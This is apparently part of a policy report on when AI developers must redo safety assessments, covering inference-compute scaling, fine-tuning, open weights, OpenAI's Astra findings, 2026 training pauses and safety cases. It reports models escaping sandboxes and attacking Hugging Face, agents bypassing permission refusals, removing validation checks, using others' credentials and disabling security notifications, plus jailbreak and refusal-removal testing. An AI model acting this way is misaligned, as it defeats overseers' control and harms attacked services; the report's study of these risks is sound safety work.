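The most careful recent measurements of how inference compute affects scores come from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues gave models far more tokens than usual, summarised the models' earlier work when it grew too long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. The table compares scores at the usual token limit, or at the top of the range where that limit is a range, with scores at the new limit. The last column is calculated from these figures, assuming that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of tokens.

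| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
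| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained little because its limit rose by only about a third. At the same rate, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. HealthBench hardly improved with 625 times as many tokens, so more compute does not help on every benchmark. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain (±11.0 points) because it is based on only 12 problems.

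McFadyen and colleagues use a simple check to see whether a score has levelled off by the token limit, B:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the score at a given number of tokens, and g is the rate of improvement in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 25 million tokens and 62% with 50 million, g is 2 / 0.301, or about 6.6. The researchers treat a value below 1 as weak growth. On a set of hacking challenges, g was still above 1 for all ten models they examined at 50 million tokens, which is twenty times the limit in AISI's standard cyber tests. A developer that finds g well above 1 has measured the model's performance at that token budget but hasn't found its maximum.

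Feedback makes extra attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. An attacker who can run an exploit to see if it works has the same advantage. Newer models also tend to achieve more with large budgets, so tests with a fixed limit may understate the abilities of each generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets.

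Users decide how much inference compute to buy, within the developer's limits, so a price cut can raise the risk. In the earlier exploit example, twenty attempts gave a 64% probability of success. If the price halves, the same money buys forty attempts, and the probability rises to 87%. Whether an attacker can practically make more attempts depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many on a private copy of a program, but doing so on a live system would risk discovery.

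### Customer fine-tuning, wider access and weaker safeguards

When a developer offers fine-tuning, customers supply the training examples and so have some control over how the model behaves. Fine-tuning can teach new skills, but it can also expose skills that refusals had hidden. The standard gpt-oss scored 0 on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues trained a version to comply and to do well in biology, and it scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

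Before a developer offers fine-tuning, its assessors should fine-tune a copy of the model through the same service and repeat the capability and refusal tests. OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can bring an existing model back under its Preparedness Framework. It also says that versions fine-tuned from a model below its "High" threshold ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has risen significantly. A developer is unlikely to find such a reason if nobody tests the customers' versions.

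Giving more people access to a model can raise its risk without changing any of its capability scores. If one user in 100,000 tries to cause serious harm, 2,000 vetted customers will probably include no such user, but 20 million subscribers will include about 200. A developer that widens access therefore has to revisit its threat model, consider which attackers the new group might include, and test whether its safeguards can stop them.

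Small changes in safeguards can also have large effects. If a classifier that stops 99% of harmful requests drops to 95%, five times as many get through. Although the developer controls the classifier, attackers can also weaken it by finding new ways around it. To catch such a drop, testers can run the same set of attacks on the complete product before and after each change, and add new attacks as people discover them. Monitoring usage after release may reveal more attacks.

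### ChatGPT agent as a worked example

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and read data from connected services such as Google Drive. It was the first product OpenAI classed as "high" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and several small improvements could together push a model over it.

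It would be easy to assume that OpenAI had taken o3, its earlier reasoning model, and added tools. In fact, ChatGPT agent was a new model in the same family, with further training that included resistance to prompt injection and asking users for confirmation. To separate the effects of tools and training, OpenAI would have had to test both the old and the new weights with both the old and the new tools. In an invented example, the scores might be:

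| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 30 | 38 |
| New weights | 33 | 48 |

The tools alone add 8 points and the training alone adds 3, but together they add 18. The remaining 7 points come from combining them, perhaps because the model has learned to use the new tools well.

The system card contains only parts of such a comparison. On hacking challenges without browsing, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3, so training probably added little there. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found the agent roughly level with o3 in biology except on tasks that required finding and combining several sources. On ten hard questions of that kind, the agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. The improvement was therefore connected with retrieval, but the share that came from training is unknown because the card does not show whether o3 would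 have gained as much from the same tools.

The product also changed without notice while SecureBio was testing it. It apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches and began to answer after a single short step, and on some tests it scored below o3. Outside testers should therefore ask the developer to tell them when it changes the settings of a product they are testing.

New tools created risks that had little to do with biology. In a test where attackers tried to make the model fetch and leak sensitive data, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent built on o3. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with memory switched off and strict limits on what its code could download, and said it might revisit both decisions. OpenAI assessed the product with both restrictions in place, so lifting either should trigger a new assessment. OpenAI applied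 the same precautionary "High" classification to gpt-5-thinking in its GPT-5 system card.

### Open weights and changes that nobody can reverse

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can change all the conditions in the shorthand. They can train the model further, connect any tools, run it for as long as they can afford, remove its refusals and pass it on to anyone. The developer cannot withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to consider how easily they could reverse a deployment when they decide when to test. Before releasing open weights, they must judge the modifications that others could make. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it should test for the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

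Wallace and colleagues carried out this test for OpenAI. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could train an existing model further but not build one as good from scratch. They trained one version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They compared these with o3 and, in biology, with three open-weight models from other companies.

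The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The extra training improved hacking ability only a little, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either field, and OpenAI released the weights in August 2025.

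The biology result left a smaller safety margin than this conclusion suggests. OpenAI regarded o3 as below "High", but it had said in July that its earlier models were on the cusp of that level. A model roughly equal to o3 may be on the cusp too, and other people could keep improving gpt-oss indefinitely. Wallace and colleagues used basic scaffolds and fairly small training sets, and accept that they may not have brought out the model's full ability. But they did not modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also warn that a series of open-weight releases could gradually increase risk.

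A developer can no longer limit the use of an open-weight model after release, but reassessing the model can still help it warn defenders and make better decisions about its next model.

### A checklist for one tool launch

One concrete change to check is the browsing case from the discussion of the law, in which a developer lets a chatbot browse the web and run code six weeks after release.

| Question | Answer in the browsing case | What to test or decide |
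|---|---|---|
| Have the weights changed? | No | Confirm that the product uses the assessed checkpoint |
| What can the model now do? | Open web pages and run code | Repeat dangerous-capability tests with and without the tools |
| Will it compute for longer? | Probably, since it can work through many steps | Measure scores at several token limits, including what a wealthy user could buy |
| What new data can reach it? | Any web page, including an attacker's | Set tasks that need several sources, and plant hostile instructions |
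| Do the safeguards cover the new behaviour? | Perhaps not, if classifiers read only chat messages | Attack the complete product |
| Will more people have access? | Only if the new tools attract them | Revisit the threat model, or begin with a small group |
| Can the developer reverse the change? | Yes | Decide who can switch the tools off, and on what evidence |

Suppose this is the model from the earlier example, which solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks when a score of 50 would have led to action. If it had a terminal but no browser in those tests, the developer must repeat them with both. If the model now solves 52 tasks, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch, even though the weights haven't changed since the developer cleared them six weeks earlier.

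### When generous testing makes a repeat unnecessary

An earlier capability result can stand in for a new one under these conditions:

- The weights are the same.
- The original test used tools, data and token limits at least as powerful as those in the launch.
- Refusals did not hold the score down.
- The score was below the level for action, with a margin for better scaffolds.
- The test was not saturated.

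OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires testers to use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to fine-tune the model if its weights will be public.

An elaborate test setup can produce a lower score than a plain one. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% on "low". It is therefore safer to try several setups than to rely on one elaborate one, keeping the highest score and a record of the settings that produced it.

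Results from safeguard tests are harder to carry over than capability results. A developer can measure a model's capabilities with a browser in the laboratory, but it has to test the filters, permissions and confirmation steps in the finished product. This matters most for a model already above a capability threshold. Capability results also go out of date. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability and says it reassesses its tests as techniques improve. If a developer tested a model with a browser and thorough elicitation in June, it has a good case for adding that browser in July without repeating the capability tests. By the following June, better scaffolds may let the model do more than those tests showed.

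## Repeating the assessment during training and internal use

A developer that follows this checklist only before each launch can still assess a model too late. During training and testing, the developer gives the model tools, code to run and computers to work on, so the model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. An assessment just before release could not have prevented these break-ins.

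The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's policy. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development when a model reaches the "Critical" level, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests suggest that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI's own research lacked the adequate protection that its products already had.

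California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Others besides OpenAI's opponents share the general concern. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially as risks now emerge during development itself.

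### OpenAI's review at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a three-stage procedure. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests a model inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, its employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations get access. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and the reviewers judge both the model and its safeguards.

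During research, OpenAI looks for evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. It does not yet trust that evidence enough, so it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. To test the containment, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

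Assessment also continues within a training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff track how often monitors flag misbehaviour from one training step to the next. They use the results to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run, which amounts to a trigger based on behaviour instead of capability.

Internal deployment removes much of the containment. Employees can give the model access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post. The review before this stage therefore has to rely more on alignment, live monitoring and limits on what the model may do. OpenAI tests whether agents bypass explicit refusals of permission, expose sensitive data, attack systems outside their task or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. It also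 uses "auditor" agents to search for failures that its fixed tests miss. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and removing validation checks that blocked their progress.

Some failures appear only in real work. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. A fixed test might never have included that instruction. Internal use therefore provides evidence for the next review, but that evidence is limited because OpenAI's researchers use models differently from most customers and are not trying to commit crimes with them. The developer still has to test the model against criminal misuse before external deployment.

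OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed with" its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff, and that a board committee may oversee them. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its advice, so the people who want to launch a model can overrule its reviewers, subject to the board.

### What is in force and what OpenAI has only proposed

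On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers "should be required" to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said this would ideally be a safety case, but called that an aspiration and acknowledged that AI developers would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the main technical guidelines:

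- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating during training. They should clean the training data with AI agents and manual review, and penalise attempts to exploit the environment.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which work must stop.
- Automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought.
- Developers should attack their own sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier runs, and close any gaps.
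- They should keep records of what agents did in storage that nobody can alter, and use live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

Using a frontier checkpoint to attack a sandbox is risky because a strong model may escape, but a weaker model may miss a gap that a stronger one would use. OpenAI therefore recommends a safety analysis before each such test. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that followed all of them would still need separate reviews for internal and external deployment.

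OpenAI's posts mix completed changes with plans. The table separates them.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Safeguards during development for any "Critical" model | In force since 2025 |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force by 18 August 2026 |
| Safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment | In force by 18 November, according to OpenAI |
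| Structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run | Proposed on 28 September; by November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases |
| A framework setting out how to write that documentation | In preparation in September |
| A rewritten Preparedness Framework | Announced on 18 August; apparently unpublished in early November |

The November post describes OpenAI's safety cases as a new process, which does not mean that every run has to wait for one. The September proposal would make the documentation a condition of continuing.

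The rewritten framework matters because the current one ties most of its duties to capability levels. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the rewrite was under way. In early November, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed recent posts going back to 7 October, and none was a new framework. OpenAI could have published one elsewhere or later, but the April 2025 version appears to be still in force. OpenAI used that version's definition of "Critical" when it judged Astra in September.

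### Astra from August to September 2026

Astra is the clearest recorded case of a developer changing its finding about a model before release. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was "Critical" for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

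- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

Before confirming the finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all agentic uses of the model, including training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI confirmed the finding 25 days later. If its policy had required confirmation before it acted, staff could have kept using a "Critical" model under the old controls for most of August. Even so, the finding came after internal work with Astra had begun, since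 OpenAI had work to pause.

On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the result was hard to interpret because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

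Expert-led tests provided stronger evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-defended operating system. These results are close to the harm the threshold describes, while a benchmark of known flaws is only an indirect sign of it.

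The published examples cover one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, so they do not by themselves establish that Astra can do this in "many" critical systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a slightly lower bar than "without human intervention". OpenAI seems to have resolved these doubts in favour of caution.

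OpenAI then added several safeguards. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks more reliably. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and other layers are meant to catch the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk have a broader range of requests refused. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that may be unauthorised. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access to defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

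OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. That conclusion holds only while the monitor and the access limits stay in place.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra needed its own finding

On 1 September, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model so far, partly because it was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. On 28 September, news outlets revealed that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

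Capability usually rises from one model to the next, which gives developers some basis for comparing a new model with an older one, but alignment may not follow that pattern. For example, further reinforcement learning could teach a model to persist at difficult tasks, which can include ignoring a refusal of permission. A developer that relied on Astra's good results and the small change in version number would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in the mistaken belief that it was still as well aligned.

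In its November post, OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI still introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, and on 26 October it published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. An addendum can save work if a new model resembles an old one, but the developer still has to repeat the tests of behaviour. OpenAI accepts that evidence that established confidence in one generation may no longer be enough for the next.

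### The training pauses of summer 2026

The safety problems at OpenAI led to several separate pauses, which news reports sometimes treat as one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first three, though the largest run was still on hold when the paper was published. Anthropic described its pause in a post on 31 August.

| Developer | What stopped | How long, or when it restarted |
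|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models in research clusters, in runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the July incident; OpenAI then approved workloads one by one |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, after an agent got round network controls on 20 September | 11 days |
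| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the training environments |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety for the first time. The first restarts followed new evidence and new controls. While the largest run was paused, OpenAI trained smaller models, studied their behaviour and tested its safeguards. It restarted the run once the new safety and security requirements were in place.

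The agent got limited internet access on 20 September, 23 days after that restart. Its escape shows that the containment still had a gap after weeks of work. But the agent may have come from a different run, so the escape does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to restart the large one. A developer needs to retest its sandboxes as its models improve, just as it retests the models.

Anthropic's position is harder to follow. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had already said that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Twelve days after the Axios report, it disclosed its own pause. If the "several weeks" had already passed by then, the pause was under way when Axios published Anthropic's claim.

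Both statements can be accurate. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on a whole group of models, while Anthropic stopped using particular training environments (sets of tasks and tools) that it considered higher-risk. A selective pause interrupts less training and works well if the developer can tell which environments are dangerous. After an unexpected escape, the developer has less reason to trust its ability to identify them, so a broader pause is safer until it understands what went wrong.

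### What earlier assessment costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If monitored inference makes up half of a training run's compute, monitoring adds about 10% to the run's total, and if it makes up a quarter, monitoring adds about 5%. Monitored inference can make up a large share of reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of the run generating attempts for the developer to grade.

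Delay may be a greater burden than monitoring. At the growth rate used earlier, 15x a year, effective compute increases by about 11% in two weeks, so a developer that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall that far behind an otherwise equal competitor. OpenAI probably lost less ground, because it paused only some of its work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries should start building tools to coordinate their pace. Such coordination would reduce the disadvantage of stopping alone.

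Failing to assess early also costs money. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computation to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The estimate excludes staff time, legal costs and the harm to the companies attacked.

False alarms interrupt useful work, so OpenAI puts possible problems through several increasingly thorough automated checks before alerting anyone. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false positive, they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after its activity was first flagged without OpenAI missing either target. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload from producing further output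 within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the time needed to stop the work, but not the time needed to detect a problem or decide what to do.

### The checkpoint tested and the model released

Every assessment during training describes a checkpoint that the developer will soon replace. If the developer tests a model on Monday and trains it until Friday, Monday's results are only indirect evidence about Friday's model. AISI's results for the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview show how large the uncertainty can be. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by recording which checkpoint produced each result, repeating a small set of capability and behaviour tests on the final checkpoint, and treating any later training as a new change.

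The product can also differ from the tested system even when the weights are identical. OpenAI measured Astra on the new V8 test with Daybreak Blue access, which allows more cyber work than the default version. The results therefore probably overstate what an ordinary customer can do, and they provide little evidence about whether the default safeguards work.

Tests of behaviour raise a different problem. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model with a very hard task has a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never tried. But a count of zero does not mean a rate of zero. If a model makes no attempt in n independent tests, the highest true rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

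1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3% for 100 tests. A model with that rate would attack about 30 times if it met 1,000 similar opportunities in real work. OpenAI's September post does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot calculate the limit for Astra.

Astra may also have recognised the honeypots as tests. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect recognising a test to make a model look safer than it is. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, it is reasonable to rank Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol based on the honeypots, but they are a poor way to estimate how often either model would misbehave inside the company.

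### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check when OpenAI announced a finding, a pause or a release, and whether a system card followed. They usually cannot see which checkpoint the reviewers examined, who objected, or whether employees were already using the model. Anthropic's rule on publishing an analysis within 30 days of a worrying finding about an internal model gives outsiders a little more information, but only after Anthropic has made the finding.

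On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is partly a result of promises it made in a voluntary White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and the monitoring records.
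- Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against the company, and whether anyone would detect it if they did.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training, and will see some safety case documents.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

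METR's access is the most relevant here, because comparing several checkpoints from one run can show whether behaviour worsened between them. Apollo's terms give it some independence. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce, however, may not tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about.

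OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall well short of that pledge, because they are brief, the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed make similar criticisms. They are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their point about access. None of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, so the public will still have to rely on OpenAI's own statement that a model passed its review before employees began to use it.

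## Deciding how much of the assessment to redo

When a trigger is met, part of the assessment may be out of date, but the developer still has to decide how much to repeat. Carrying every old finding forward takes no work but may leave a dangerous change untested, while repeating everything is too slow for a developer that updates its model often. After most changes, some findings still hold, a short set of checks can confirm others, and a few need new work. To sort them, the developer has to know what each finding depended on.

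### A record of what each finding depends on

A dependency record lists what each finding in an assessment depends on: the checkpoint, tools, inference compute, elicitation, safeguards, users and threat model. The table shows part of the record for the invented model that solved 45 of 100 hacking tasks.

| Finding | Model and tools | Compute and elicitation | Safeguards | Users and threat model |
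|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Solves 45 of 100 hacking tasks (action begins at 50) | Checkpoint 12 with a terminal | 2 million tokens per task, one week of elicitation | None, with refusals removed | Unskilled criminals |
| B. Refuses 95% of harmful requests | Checkpoint 12, chat only | Default settings, jailbreaks known in June | Refusal training | Any subscriber |
| C. Classifier stops 99% of test attacks | Chat messages only | Attacks known in June | Classifier version 3 | Any subscriber |
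| D. Overall risk is acceptable | As in A, B and C | As in A, B and C | All of them together | 2 million subscribers |

When something changes, the developer marks every finding whose conditions the change affects, and then every conclusion that depends on a marked finding. If the developer replaces the classifier, it marks C and therefore D, while A and B remain valid. If it trains the model further, it marks A, B and D, and must also check whether the new model words its answers in ways that are new to the classifier. If an entry is blank, the developer can't show that the finding is unaffected and should mark it too.

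A marked finding may still be true, so the developer should next ask how much the result would have to change to alter its decision. Suppose the decision would change if the model solved 50 hacking tasks. If it had solved only 15, a small update would be very unlikely to take it to 50, and a quick automated test would be enough. If it had solved 45, the same update would warrant the full hacking test. The developer also has to repeat the full test if no quick test measures the relevant skill.

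Some conditions are easy to leave out of the record. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for a hypothetical developer that wants to follow the EU Code, though METR cautions that it is not necessarily ideal. It lists information that evaluators should receive, such as whether training silently reduced a dangerous capability, whether the model performs much better with a tool the evaluators lack, and whether training penalised reasoning that looked deceptive. If it did, a finding that the model's reasoning looks honest is much weaker evidence.

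### Safety cases and their upkeep

The record shows which findings a change affects. A safety case also explains why those findings support the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. For the invented model, the claim might be that it gives unskilled criminals little help in breaking into company networks. The evidence is the score of 45, and the argument is the experts' view that a model scoring below 50 cannot get such a criminal past the hardest step. If criminals learn to combine the model with a rival's, the evidence is still accurate, but the argument fails.

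Safety cases come from older industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers there begin the safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until decommissioning. The paper criticises work on frontier AI for concentrating on the decision to deploy, so that a model counts as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. It points out that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for their safety.

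When a case rests on design decisions, it is easier to see which changes would break it. Suppose a developer argues that its model knows little about dangerous pathogens because it filtered them out of the training data. Anyone who later adds unfiltered biology papers can see that the argument no longer holds. If the developer's only evidence were a low test score, nobody would know which later change might raise it. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a diagram covering two hazards, and have not shown it working inside an AI company.

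They also discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. This only partly answers the objection, because staff who have to argue that an updated model is still safe have a reason to look for evidence that it is. Listing in advance what would defeat the argument, as the EU Code requires, makes it harder for them to be selective.

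In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which developers would revise partly by automated means. According to Lee and colleagues, the proposal ties claims to live measurements called Safety Performance Indicators. A developer might set a 2% limit on the share of known jailbreaks that get past its safeguards. When the share exceeds that limit, software flags the claim that depends on it for staff to review. This catches gradual decline in anything the developer already measures, but not a threat that nobody has thought to measure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists several changes of that kind, including new routes to harm and steps outside the AI system that become easier.

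Lee and colleagues offer a reusable argument that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests, that the new version's live indicators are within preset limits, and that someone approved the revised case.

Their test for the comparison is "no statistically significant degradation", which is too weak. Suppose the old version refuses 95% of 400 harmful requests and the new one refuses 93% of another 400. The standard error of the difference, calculated as for two checkpoints, is about 1.7 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.3. The loss is not statistically significant, yet the new version may be answering twice as many harmful requests. The fewer requests a developer tries, the less likely it is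 to find significant degradation.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues use a better rule, a non-inferiority test. The developer decides in advance how large a loss it would accept and then must show that the true loss is smaller. With a limit of 3 points, the update above fails. If the refusal rates stayed at 95% and 93%, the developer would need more than 4,000 requests per version to show that the loss was within the limit. The paper's only worked case applies such a limit to an AI system that helps a government assess tenders, so the argument for updates has not yet been tested on a real frontier model.

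Companies promise less than these proposals would require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Google DeepMind's policy that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Under that wording, someone has to notice a problem and decide that it matters before the company reopens a safety case.

### Quick tests and deep dives

One way to avoid repeating the whole assessment is to separate automated tests from expert studies, as OpenAI does in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations" and gives each an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Before deployment, OpenAI runs these tests on every model the framework covers. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can either decide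 whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. A deep dive may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.

OpenAI describes deep dives as periodic checks on the automated tests but sets no interval for them. If a model scores below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. If an automated test stopped working, it could keep producing low scores, and the group would lack the usual reason to order the deep dive that would expose the fault. A developer can avoid this by scheduling some deep dives regardless of the scores.

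The framework has a similar gap for small updates. It covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but a developer cannot know that an increase is unexpectedly large until it has tested the update. The rule works only if OpenAI runs some tests on every update, including those it expects to be trivial.

METR spells out more of the occasions for light testing. Its hypothetical developer runs light evaluations at points such as these:

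- each doubling of effective compute
- the end of each post-training phase
- before new teams get access
- before the model gets new tools
- before the model runs significant internal operations
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

The developer starts with automated screening and moves to more intensive tests if the screening, monitoring after release or a serious incident raises concern. It carries out a full assessment before release and again whenever there is a material change in the model's capabilities, tendencies, configurations or tools, or in the assumptions behind the developer's risk judgement. Including the assumptions is useful because it would cover a change such as criminals starting to combine two models.

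### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The EU Code sets out the most detailed conditions for relying on an earlier assessment. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk.

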